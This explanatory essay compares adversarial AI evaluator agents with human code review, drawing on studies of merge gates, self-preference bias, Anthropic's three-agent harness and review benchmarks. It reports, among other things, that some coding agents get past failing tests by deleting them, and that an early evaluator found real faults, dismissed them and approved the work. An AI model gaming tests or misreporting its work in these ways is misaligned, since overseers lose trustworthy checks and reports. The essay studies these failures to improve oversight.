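# Adversarial evaluator agents and human review of AI-written code: which changes need which reviewer

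## What do an evaluator agent and a human reviewer each decide?

In code review, someone other than the author examines an edit to a program before it joins the team's shared code. Programmers submit the edit as a single unit called a change, which the code-hosting site GitHub calls a pull request and Meta calls a diff. Accepting a change into the shared code is called a merge. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, which had a moderator, fixed roles and written checklists. Reviews moved from meetings to mailing lists and then, in the 2000s, to web tools in which a reviewer reads the change alone, comments on particular lines, and approves it or withholds approval.

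Coding agents, AI systems that search a codebase, edit files and run commands with little supervision, now write many code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51 per cent in a year, mostly because of such agents. One response is to give some of the review work to an evaluator agent, an AI system separate from the agent that wrote the code, which examines the change and returns findings or a verdict. An evaluator agent has an adversarial mandate if its instructions tell it to look for reasons to reject the change instead of confirming that the change is sound.

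An evaluator agent and a human reviewer can look for the same faults in the same lines. The agent judges the code, and people decide in advance whether its judgement is advice or is enough to merge the change. In direct human review, a person other than the author reads the change, decides whether it may merge, and shares responsibility for the outcome.

### The path of a change

Suppose a web shop's developer asks a coding agent to keep customers logged in longer. After a login, the server gives the browser a session token, a string that the browser sends with each later request in place of the password. A few lines of server code check each time that the token is genuine and has not expired. The agent changes this check so that the server renews a token that is close to expiry. The agent works on a branch, a separate line of the code's history, so the developer can still discard the change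 without affecting anyone else.

Automated tests run once the agent submits the change. They execute parts of the program and compare the results with what its developers expect, and a project can block any change that fails them, as GitHub's *About protected branches* explains. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns of code that "compiles, passes every test, and is wrong", for example because it lacks a permission check on a path no test exercises. The session-token change could have such a fault. If a renewal and a logout reach the server at the same moment, the session may survive the logout, even though tests that log in, renew and log out in that order all pass. The same guide reports that some agents get past failing tests by removing them, so a reviewer has to check what a change does to the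 tests before trusting their result.

Review is the next stage that can stop the change. A project on GitHub can require a set number of approvals, or the approval of a code owner, the person or team that must agree to changes in a given part of the codebase. A reviewer with sufficient permissions can block the merge by requesting changes. The project can also cancel earlier approvals when the author adds new edits, which prevents unread code from being merged under an old approval. Busy projects then use a merge queue, which runs the tests again on the newest shared code, because changes that pass separately can fail when combined. By default, these rules don't apply to administrators.

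A team can undo a faulty merge with a revert, a later change that reverses it. The mistake usually does little harm until deployment, when the merged code goes into the running system that users depend on. Some companies deploy every merge automatically, so approving a merge in effect approves its deployment too. Others keep a second gate before deployment. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can require a named person's approval, delay deployment by up to 30 days, or bar whoever started the deployment from approving it.

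Engineers at Meta release changes in stages, starting with a small trial called a canary. They watch the system's logs and roll back the change if something breaks. Rolling back the session-token change would end the fault, but it would not protect any data that a stranger had already read through a session that should have ended.

### What review is for

Finding defects is the most obvious purpose of review. A reviewer also checks whether the change solves the right problem (intent) and whether the solution fits the rest of the system (design). For the session-token change, somebody has to ask whether the shop should keep people logged in on shared computers at all, and the answer isn't in the code. Security is partly a matter of defects too, but the reviewer has to read the code differently, imagining what a hostile user would do with it.

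Other purposes of code review concern the team more than the code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, list sharing knowledge, introducing newcomers, keeping track of what colleagues are doing, and governance. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, adds accountability, meaning that identifiable people answer for what enters the system.

Recent papers disagree about how much of this an agent can take over. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can serve all four goals of review (defect detection, standards, knowledge transfer and team awareness) at lower cost, and that requiring human approval only makes the review queue the limit on how much a team delivers. The list omits accountability, which is the hardest to hand over. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), which draws on developers' expectations, points out that tools can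 evaluate code but cannot bear responsibility for the evaluation. A company can still make the author, or the team that configured the agent, responsible for changes no one has read, and that rule can work if the company sets it before the first failure.

Practice has moved toward a division of labour. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large software company. Of the 322 who answered questions on how their reviewing had changed, 71 per cent said it had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. Half also found review less valuable than before for learning new ways of coding, while 28 per cent did not. So keeping a human reviewer does not by itself preserve all the benefits that review used to provide.

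The web-hosting company Vercel divides the work in a similar way. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (2026), Phamous, Taylor and Dodds separate alignment (agreement on what to build and how) from verification (confirmation that the result works). They argue that most changes in a mature codebase need only verification and that AI does this well. The distinction is useful, but someone still has to notice when an apparently small change contains a design decision.

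### Comments, approvals and four arrangements

The author of a change may ignore a reviewer's comment, but an approval counts toward the number required to merge. By default, Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, leaves only comments when it reviews a change, and these don't count as approvals. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit approvals that do count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). They can limit these approvals to chosen file paths.

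A team can give an evaluator agent the power to block changes without the power to approve them. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes an evaluator that does neither, but a team can write a script that counts its serious findings and refuses the merge if there are any. An agent that can block but not approve may waste people's time with false alarms, but it cannot let a bad change through on its own authority.

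Who counts as an independent reviewer also depends on whom the project treats as the author. When a developer asks Copilot for a change, GitHub does not count that developer's approval toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve it. Agarwal and colleagues found that on public GitHub projects, the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 per cent of agent-written changes. Whether independent review appears more or less common for agents' changes than for people's depends on whether one counts that developer as the author or as a reviewer.

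These choices give four arrangements. With a human alone, a person reads the change and decides, and no evaluator agent takes part.

When an agent advises and a human approves, the agent reports its findings first and the human can then disagree with them. Anthropic's evaluator and Copilot's default setting both work this way. Newman and colleagues note that Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, require human review of every change. Under such a rule, an agent can advise on a change but not approve it.

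An agent may also approve a change before a human reads it. Meta permits this for some human-written changes. Once automated checks and an evaluator agent have passed the change, its author can merge it immediately, and a colleague reads it afterwards. The colleague can't prevent the merge and can only ask for a revert or a fix, so the arrangement depends on how easily the team can undo a mistake.

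Finally, an agent can approve a change that no human reads. Meta waives the later reading for changes that meet stricter criteria, and it merges some machine-written changes after a delay during which a person can still reject them. Auto-approval means that a change merges on automated checks alone, whether or not a person reads it later. These checks differ between companies. Meta's agent looks for bugs and security faults in the code. Vercel's classifier, as Phamous and colleagues describe it, labels each change as high or low risk, and a low-risk label triggers approval. The label is a judgement about the kind of change, so a change labelled low-risk can still be wrong.

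### Three changes that call for different treatment

Suppose the shop's agents submit two more changes. One removes dead code, which nothing calls any more, from an internal tool for printing reports. The other is a database migration, a script that changes a database's structure. When deployed, it deletes the column that holds customers' old delivery notes.

The dead-code removal is unlikely to fail, since no part of the program uses dead code. If the agent overlooked a caller, a report would fail to print, a few employees would complain, and a revert would restore the code within minutes. Meta's evaluator treats dead-code removal as one sign of a safe change. A change like this is routine because it is unlikely to fail, and any failure would affect few people and be easy to undo.

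The session-token change is perhaps a tenth the size of the report tool and much more dangerous. Its most likely faults involve unusual timing and hostile requests, which ordinary tests tend to miss, and they would affect every customer with an account. The code is just as easy to revert, but reverting it cannot make stolen data private again. Vercel has a human review every change to authentication, the part of a system that establishes who a user is.

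The column deletion is probably correct. But if another program still reads the column, that program will break when the migration runs, and during a staged release the older version of the shop's own software may break too. Reverting the script would not restore the deleted notes, so the team would have to recover them from a backup, if it has one, and reconcile the copy with everything customers have entered since. The damage would occur at deployment rather than at the merge. Anthropic's sample instructions for reviewers list backward-incompatible migrations among the most serious findings, along with data leaks.

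A change is high-risk if it is likely to fail, or if its failure would be far-reaching or hard to undo. The number of lines changed is a poor guide to risk. Some companies reduce this judgement to a risk score, calculated before the merge, that estimates how likely the change is to cause harm.

### Scarce attention and shared mistakes

The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues already spends six to ten hours a week on review. Reading an agent's verdict takes far less of their attention, although the price varies widely: Vercel pays about five cents to classify a change, while Anthropic's more thorough review averages $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes. But an agent can't simply replace a colleague, because it is less independent of the model that wrote the code. Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. Two models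 trained on similar material may misread a requirement in the same way, and two instances of one model have even more in common.

Experiments support this worry, but not conclusively. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that one model had written. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by it and one by another developer's model together found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the other model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Because Song planted the errors, the test also does not show how well a model detects its own mistakes.

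*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could improve programs by reviewing them, using 116 programming-contest problems. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its own drafts, it repaired three programs and broke three, so the share of correct programs stayed at 91.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts from 71.6 to 84.5 per cent correct, so self-review can help. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the share of correct programs fell to 82.8 per cent, so using a different model does not guarantee a better check. The reviewers rewrote programs and could not run them, so their task differed from deciding whether a change to a large system may merge.

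Adding an agent's advice does not clearly reduce reviewers' workload if a person must still approve every change. Newman and colleagues found no correlation between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. Overloaded teams may be the ones that adopt such tools, which would hide a benefit, but a simpler explanation is that reviewers still have to find time to read every change. Saving reviewers more time requires the agent's approval to replace a person's for some changes, and no person would then check those changes for mistakes that the agent shares with the code's author.

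## How does an adversarial evaluator agent work?

An evaluator agent usually runs on the same kind of model as the agent that wrote the code, and without special instructions it tends to approve what it reads. Its builder counters this by choosing what the evaluator sees, what it can do and what it must produce before its verdict counts. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes in detail how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this. A harness is the ordinary software around a model that controls what text the model receives, which tools it can use and which agent works next. In Anthropic's system, three Claude agents build a complete web application from a request of a few sentences.

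### Why Anthropic separated the evaluator from the author

Rajasekaran wanted Claude to design web pages and build working applications without human help. Agents asked to judge their own work confidently praised it, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether a page looks good, but poor judgement also hindered agents on tasks with checkable outcomes.

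Researchers have measured a related tendency called self-preference, in which a model acting as a judge favours its own output over that of other models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured it with a ratio that equals 1 when there is no such preference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. The bias also grew with the length of the output, perhaps because long outputs are harder to evaluate. The size of the bias is uncertain, though, because a strong model may rightly prefer its own work to a weaker model's, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements did not separate justified preference from bias. Rajasekaran's complaint doesn't depend on the size of the bias, since an agent that approves its own broken application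 is wrong however it rates other models' work.

The remedy was to have a separate agent judge the work. Rajasekaran took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces output such as images and a second tries to tell it from the real thing. In the harness, the evaluator writes criticism and the generator uses it to revise the work, but neither agent is trained as those networks are. The separate evaluator was still inclined to be generous to other models' work, because it was a language model too, but making it sceptical proved much easier than making a generator critical of itself.

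### From a short request to a graded application

The first agent, the planner, expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The specification describes the product and its broad technical design but leaves out the details of the code, because a wrong detail would spread into everything built on it.

The generator then builds one feature at a time, each in a stretch of work called a sprint. Before writing any code, it proposes what it will build and how the evaluator can verify the result. The evaluator checks that this is the right thing to build, and the two agents exchange files to revise the proposal until they agree. This agreement, called the sprint contract, defines what "done" means for that sprint. Contracts can be very detailed. In one run, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for a video game level editor.

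A contract for the web shop's session-token change might state that a session must stay closed after logout, even if a renewal request arrives at the same moment. The evaluator would then have to test a case that the shop's ordinary tests leave out. But if neither agent thinks of the case, the contract will omit it too.

After the generator has built the feature and checked its own work, the evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would, using Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser. It also sends requests directly to the server and checks what the application has stored in its database. Rajasekaran added this step because applications from earlier harnesses often looked impressive but failed when someone tried to use them.

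The evaluator grades each sprint on the bugs it found and on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Every criterion has a hard threshold, and a sprint fails if it falls below any of them. If the evaluator averaged the grades instead, an attractive design could make up for a feature that doesn't work. When a sprint fails, the generator receives detailed feedback on what went wrong.

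### Correcting an evaluator that was too lenient

The first versions of the evaluator did this job badly. Rajasekaran watched it identify real faults, argue that they were not a big deal and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. Telling such an agent to look harder would solve only part of the problem, because it had already found some of the faults and dismissed them. Anyone who read only the verdicts would not have known that it had found them.

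Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs for judgements that differed from a human's and rewrote its prompt to correct them. Its grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this. In the earlier work on web pages, Rajasekaran had also given it sample evaluations with detailed scores. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* notes that people remain important for this initial calibration. The resulting standard was largely one engineer's, so a team with other priorities would have to repeat the calibration on its own code.

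The wording of the criteria also affected the pages the generator produced, with the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushing them toward a similar look. Even after tuning, the evaluator overlooked small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested.

### What the harness cost and when it paid

Rajasekaran first compared the harness with a single agent by asking each to write a program for making retro video games. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the harness cost more than 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games did not respond to the player's input because the code that defined the characters was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. The harness produced a playable game, although a character could overlap a platform and a large wall blocked the way forward.

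The comparison shows what the extra spending produced in one case, but not how much of the gain came from the evaluator, because the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints. The harness therefore attempted far more than the single agent did.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed parts of the harness one at a time to see which still mattered. The new model could work for over two hours without sprints, so the evaluator examined the application at the end of the build instead. Building a music production program took about 4 hours and cost $124. In its first round of feedback, the evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In its second, it found that the recording button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The specification called for these features, but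 the generator had left them out or built only the parts users could see. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music because Claude cannot hear.

Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task exceeds what the current model does reliably alone. With Opus 4.5, the test applications were close to that limit, and the evaluator caught significant problems throughout. With Opus 4.6, the generator could handle more of the work by itself, and the evaluator became "unnecessary overhead" for that work, though it still helped with the hardest parts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says more generally that harnesses contain assumptions about a model's weaknesses, which newer models can make obsolete.

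A team therefore has to repeat the comparison when it changes models. For code review, it also has to consider how much harm a failure could do. Even if an agent writes session code correctly nearly every time, an evaluator that catches the rare mistake could be worth paying for.

### Anthropic's Code Review

The harness builds new applications, whereas Anthropic's Code Review product, released on 9 March 2026, examines changes to existing code. When a developer submits a change, several agents read it and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks their findings against how the code behaves. According to Redwerk's *Claude Code Review*, written by a contractor that sells Claude Code automation, this step tries to disprove each finding, but the product does not execute the code.

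Code Review then removes duplicate findings and ranks the rest. An "important" finding is a bug that the author should fix before merging, a "nit" is a minor issue, and a "pre-existing" finding is a bug that predates the change. Anthropic's published sample output includes an important finding about a token renewal that "races with logout, leaving stale sessions active", the same fault that the web shop's change might contain. The sample illustrates the format and is not evidence that the product would catch the fault in practice.

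The product neither approves nor blocks changes, so its GitHub check ends with a neutral result whether the review finds serious bugs, crashes, or runs out of time. A team that depends on the review therefore needs to confirm that it finished.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that 16 per cent of the company's changes received substantive review comments before it adopted the system, and 54 per cent afterwards. These self-reported figures count changes with comments, not defects found, and the announcement does not separate the agents' comments from those of human reviewers. Of changes over 1,000 lines, 84 per cent received findings, with an average of 7.5 issues, compared with 31 per cent of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. In one case the system flagged a one-line edit that would have broken authentication for a service, and the engineer said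 they would not have caught it.

Anthropic also says that its engineers mark less than 1 per cent of findings as incorrect. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that a finding counts as incorrect only if an engineer actively resolves the comment without fixing the problem. False alarms that developers ignore are not counted, so the figure probably understates how often the system is wrong. VentureBeat also reported that Anthropic had not published a controlled comparison with expert reviewers' findings.

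### Fresh context

Builders of evaluator agents combine several safeguards, each aimed at a different kind of error. One is to run the evaluator in a new session, where it cannot see the conversation that produced the code. That conversation contains the coding agent's reasons for its decisions, and an evaluator that reads them may accept them too easily. The conversation can also be very long, which makes models more likely to overlook things.

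In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, using the same material with planted errors as the later comparison of models. The score was F1, which combines the share of errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1 per cent, and chance could explain the difference between that and the fresh session. In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that the fresh session also had an advantage over a single review, but narrowed the claim after averaging all the runs and excluding one whose records could not be verified.

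The experiment therefore supports using a new session for a second look, but it does not establish that one fresh review is better than one self-review. It also does not settle whether the evaluator should see the original request. Reviewers in a new session scored 23.8 per cent when they received the request, which was lower than without it, but not significantly. However, an evaluator that never sees the request cannot tell whether the code fulfils it. A sensible compromise is to give the evaluator the requirements and withhold the author's reasoning.

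### A different model

A new session cannot remove mistakes that come from the model itself. Even *The End of Code Review* concedes that a model family may fail to notice the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. A reviewer from another model family may notice them.

In Song's comparison of models, however, a single review by a strong model from another developer did not score significantly better than a fresh review by the model that wrote the work. A cheaper model from another developer had no advantage either. The reviewers did find partly different errors. Two different models both found 41.2 per cent of the errors that either found, compared with 52.2 per cent for two sessions of the same model. A second model is therefore more useful as an addition to the first reviewer than as a replacement, and only if it is capable enough.

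In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) describes working alone with AI agents for 31 days to look for security flaws and other defects in widely used programs. In one program, agents from one model family approved 19 proposed fixes, and a model from a different family then found errors in 3 of them. The sample is small, but additional agents from the first family had not caught those errors.

*The End of Code Review* suggests requiring several agents, possibly on different models, to agree before a change may merge, so that one dissenting agent can stop a bad change. But unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it may seem, because different models can make the same mistakes. Both Song and Agarwal cite research on more than 350 language models, mostly tested on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer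 about 60 per cent of the time.

### An instruction to refute

An adversarial evaluator is told to look for what is wrong with a code change, which should help it find more defects. Many systems also tell an agent to try to show that a reported defect is not real, which should reduce false alarms.

Merely asking an agent to verify findings may achieve very little. The developer who writes at alexop.dev built a review system whose first verification step confirmed all 43 findings, then replaced that step with a stronger model that examines each finding in isolation and tries to refute it by default. According to *Capital One’s Security Agent Tries to Disprove Its Own Findings* (2026), the verifier in VulnHunter, a security tool that the bank released in July 2026, must also try to disprove every candidate finding before the tool can report it.

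Agarwal used this approach on about 171 suspected vulnerabilities, and the agents rejected about 79 per cent of them. The system at first showed some of the sceptical agents only the claim itself, so that they would not adopt the arguments for it. The rejection rate does not show how many decisions were right, and Agarwal did not test what difference the instruction made by repeating the work without it.

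At least one rejection was wrong. The agents unanimously dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour management library, because an attack seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that nobody could plausibly deliver. Another agent, assigned to look for ways to make the attack work, later found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered the flaw, which received a public vulnerability number. Agarwal's system runs agents that argue for a finding alongside those that attack it, but in this case a human had to reopen the question. Instructing agents to refute findings can thus reduce false alarms but make them miss real defects, which is not worth it in a high-risk change.

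### Running the code

Agents can also agree on a false finding. In Agarwal's first examination of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed a serious vulnerability that would supposedly let an attacker learn a secret by sending altered encrypted messages and comparing the program's responses. Another agent with a fresh context compiled the library and ran a test with three cases. The two cases with a wrong key gave identical responses, so an attacker would have learned nothing. All the reviewers had relied on the same false assumption, and further argument had not exposed it. Agarwal then required a practical test before a flaw could be reported.

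Anthropic offers a more thorough review service that works in a similar way. *Find bugs with ultrareview* states that the service independently reproduces and verifies every finding before reporting it. For the web shop, an evaluator could start the server, send a renewal and a logout at the same time, and check whether the old token still works. If it does, the developer has a reproducible failure.

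Tests can also mislead. One of Agarwal's test programs appeared to confirm a leak in a library but had detected the results of its own calculation. And an evaluator that finds no failure has examined only the cases it tried. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI-assisted research in economic theory, likewise says that a verifier that fails to break a claim when checking a proof has not certified it. The web shop's server might pass a thousand attempts and still fail under a rare combination of timings.

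### Evidence for each finding

Some systems let two agents argue about a review before the author sees it. Qiu and Gill (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Review* with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 105 programming problems. The model solved 77 per cent of them both without review and when a separate agent reviewed its solutions. It solved 87 per cent when a critic also challenged the reviewer before the author revised the code.

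The same pair did worse on 100 real changes from GitHub, where Qiu and Gill scored the agents' comments against those of human reviewers. The pair's F1 score was 0.457, below the 0.495 of a single reviewer agent. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic gave in. In another, the critic agreed with the reviewer's speculative concerns and added one of its own.

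Qiu and Gill then changed the rules of the argument. A critic who disagreed had to cite code that contradicted the finding or say it had only a concern. If it had only a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed the bug, or drop the finding if the code refuted it. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods they compared. But they wrote the new rules in response to failures on the same 100 changes, so the improvement might be smaller on other changes.

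Teams can set a similar requirement in Anthropic's Code Review. Anthropic suggests a rule that any claim about the code's behaviour must cite a file and line, because an agent may otherwise infer what a function does from its name. Approvals need evidence too. *The End of Code Review* observes that an unsure human reviewer will usually say so, whereas a model may approve without any sign of doubt. If the evaluator has to list the cases it tested, a person can at least see when an approval is based on very little testing.

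### A stopping rule

An agent that has to find faults can keep reporting them after it has run out of real ones. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review work containing five planted errors, then review it again after exchanging questions and answers with the author agent. The second round raised the average number of errors found from 2.64 to 3.03, but false alarms rose from 5.23 to 8.47. Song suggests that the reviewer invented problems once it had found the obvious ones. In early trials, it also began to criticise the author agent's answers instead of the work.

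Song counted any finding that did not match a planted error as false, so some valid observations may have been counted as false alarms. Still, the second round added roughly nine false alarms for each additional error it found. A team might accept that for the session-token change, where one missed fault could expose every customer, but probably not for the removal of dead code.

Repeated review makes more sense when the author has changed the work between rounds. In Anthropic's experiments with web pages, the generator revised its design over 5 to 15 rounds, and the results generally improved, although Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a middle version to the last. Qiu and Gill's system accepts the code if the reviewer and critic immediately agree that it has no faults, and otherwise allows them at most five exchanges on each version. Anthropic suggests reporting only important findings after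 the first review, so that a one-line fix does not go through seven rounds over style.

Limiting the number of rounds controls the cost, but reaching the limit is not evidence that the code is sound. If a serious objection remains then, a person should review the change.

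## How many defects do evaluator agents catch, and how often are they wrong?

An evaluator agent can miss a defect, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting one that doesn't exist. Recall is the share of real defects that a reviewer finds. A team needs to know both an agent's recall and how often it raises false alarms, because an agent that rejected every change would have perfect recall but be useless.

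Researchers need code changes with known defects to measure how many an evaluator agent catches and how often it is wrong. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out bugs in ChatGPT's code, and tested it partly on bugs people had deliberately inserted. Several newer benchmarks use bugs from real projects. The best agents in these tests found between a third and almost three quarters of the known bugs, depending on the models and how the researchers chose the bugs.

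### Bugs that developers had confirmed

The highest figure comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 review tasks from 98 public GitHub projects and 800 more from two private codebases at a large company. In half of the public tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug and the author had fixed it before the merge, while in the other half developers found the bug after the merge. To identify the change that introduced each of these later bugs, the researchers looked up which change had last touched the lines that the fix repaired. This method can pick out a change that didn't cause the bug, such as one that only tidied the code, so they filtered the results with a language model. They then checked 40 bugs by hand and judged that 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

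Each agent received the code from before the change, the change itself, and the change's title and description. It was not told that the change contained a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity, and three language models voted on whether any of the first five matched the known bug.

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9 per cent of the public bugs, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7 per cent. Opus 5 found 64.2 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, so it could add to human review. It also found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but a team that dropped human review might miss the remaining fifth.

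Performance was up to 25.5 per cent lower on the private codebases. In the private code, 22.8 per cent of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 per cent in the public code, but this difference explained just a fifth of the gap. The private code was also certainly absent from the models' training data, whereas a model may have seen the public projects and their later fixes. A company with a large private codebase should therefore expect lower performance than the headline figure.

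Across six leading models, the agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6 per cent of runs and commented on that file in 80.2 per cent, but they identified the bug in only 56.2 per cent. Running the code took up only about 8 per cent of their steps. They did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of edit, and better on severe bugs.

Most of these researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they ran the agents in GitHub's Copilot software. Their finding that Copilot outperformed Anthropic's Claude Code therefore deserves some caution.

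### Lower scores on other benchmarks

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 defects in Python projects, and the best found only about a third. It too started from known bug fixes, taken from the SWE-bench Verified collection, and traced each one to the change that introduced the bug. But its strongest model was GPT-5.2, which is older than the models at the top of Yang's ranking. Its agents also had less freedom than Yang's, which could search the codebase and run programs. Some of the *CR-Bench-v2* agents reviewed the text of the change in a single step, and others then criticised and revised their own review.

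Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1 per cent of the defects, although language models rated 78 per cent of its comments useful. A developer who saw only those comments would have had little reason to suspect that the tool had missed most of the defects.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) measures how many of the issues that human reviewers raised on real changes are also found by review tools. The tools tested, which included Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Devin Review, identified about 40 per cent of them. Yang and colleagues object to using human comments as the standard, because reviewers raise trivial points and miss valid ones. An agent can lose marks for leaving out a remark about style, and gets no credit for finding a bug the reviewer missed.

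Companies that sell AI code reviewers also publish figures, but they choose the tasks and decide what counts as a mistake. Anthropic, for example, decides which of its reviewer's findings count as incorrect.

### False alarms on sound changes

The tests by Yang's and Pereira's teams contain only defective changes, so they do not measure how often an agent would object to a sound one. In Yang's tests, Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, though each task had one known bug. Some of the other findings may have been real bugs that nobody had recorded rather than false alarms.

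A benchmark can solve this by including changes that are believed to be sound. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), any comment on such a change counts as a false alarm. *Sphinx* (2026) includes 50 bug-free examples in every 500, partly so that models don't learn to find fault with everything. But the other 90 per cent are defective, a much higher share than in ordinary work.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured how often AI reviewers accept wrong fixes and reject correct ones. They asked three Claude models to accept or reject 90 fixes that coding agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stronger tests and a later check of every label showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. A team most needs a reviewer for wrong fixes like these, because its own tests would have let them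 through.

Claude Opus 5.5 at its high effort setting, which lets the model do more work before answering, rejected 30 of the 55 wrong fixes and 2 of the 35 correct ones. That is a recall of 55 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 6 per cent. Because the sample had only 35 correct fixes, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 per cent. At low effort, the same model rejected only 18 of the wrong fixes and again 2 of the correct ones.

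A reviewer with this record improves the accepted work only modestly. If a sixth of the incoming fixes are wrong, as in the collection from which Shen and colleagues drew their sample, 83 per cent are correct without a reviewer, compared with 91 per cent of those Opus accepts. But the reviews cost only about 12 cents each, and the researchers did not test the model's higher effort settings.

The labels used to score the reviews are less certain than they look. When Shen and colleagues checked them after the reviews, they changed 11 of the 90. A model then judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original bug report did not require the behaviour that the failing test checked. If that judgement is right, some of the apparent misses were reasonable approvals. The fixes came from SWE-bench Verified, which Pereira's team also used. Bhati describes an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks in that collection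 that one leading model did not reliably solve, which found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them.

Shen and Zhang also have a commercial interest, because their company's product uses an AI to review code before developers can share it. But reporting that a reviewer accepts 45 per cent of wrong fixes does little to promote such a product.

### Does the adversarial mandate itself help?

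Telling an agent to look for reasons to reject a change might make it examine the code more closely and find more defects without raising more false alarms. Or it might only make the agent more willing to object, which would increase both the defects it catches and its false alarms. Testing this would require running the same model with the same tools on the same changes, once with a neutral instruction and once with a fault-seeking one, and including enough sound changes to count the false alarms. None of these benchmark studies made that comparison, so the evidence for the fault-seeking instruction is indirect.

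Yang and colleagues compared two prompts for a single agent: Copilot's default, which asks only for important findings, and an alternative that asks for a more comprehensive list, ranked by severity. With three of the four models, the alternative raised the share of known bugs that appeared in the first five findings by 4 to 6 percentage points at a similar cost. With Opus 5, the newest model in the comparison, that share barely changed, although the lists grew from about six findings to about ten. Asking for more findings pushes an agent in a similar direction to asking for reasons to reject, though the two requests are not the same.

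A prompt can have a much larger effect if it changes how the agent works. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a test on scientific papers with planted errors. Claude Code's detection rate rose by more than 30 points when a different prompt led it to use its tools extensively, with the model and tools unchanged. False alarms stayed below 10 per cent for most of the systems tested. The extra checking may have mattered more than the tone of the instruction, and the results may not apply to code because the test used scientific papers.

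*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports less encouraging results for GPT-4o, a much older model, which judged whether short Python programs met their requirements. When the prompt also asked it to explain its verdict, it accepted fewer incorrect programs (0, down from 19) but rejected more correct ones (451, up from 184). That is about 14 more correct programs rejected for each additional incorrect one it caught. The longer prompt mostly made the model more likely to reject programs, whether or not they were correct. Newer models may handle such prompts better, but a team that tested its fault-seeking prompt only on defective code would miss this problem.

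Experiments with adversarial agents don't settle the matter either. Qiu and Gill added a critic to a reviewer, and it made reviews of real changes worse until it had to cite code. But adding the critic changed the number of agents as well as their instructions, so the instructions may not explain the result. In Agarwal's work, more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, endorsed the OpenSSL flaw that did not exist. Agarwal concludes that adversarial framing alone is not enough.

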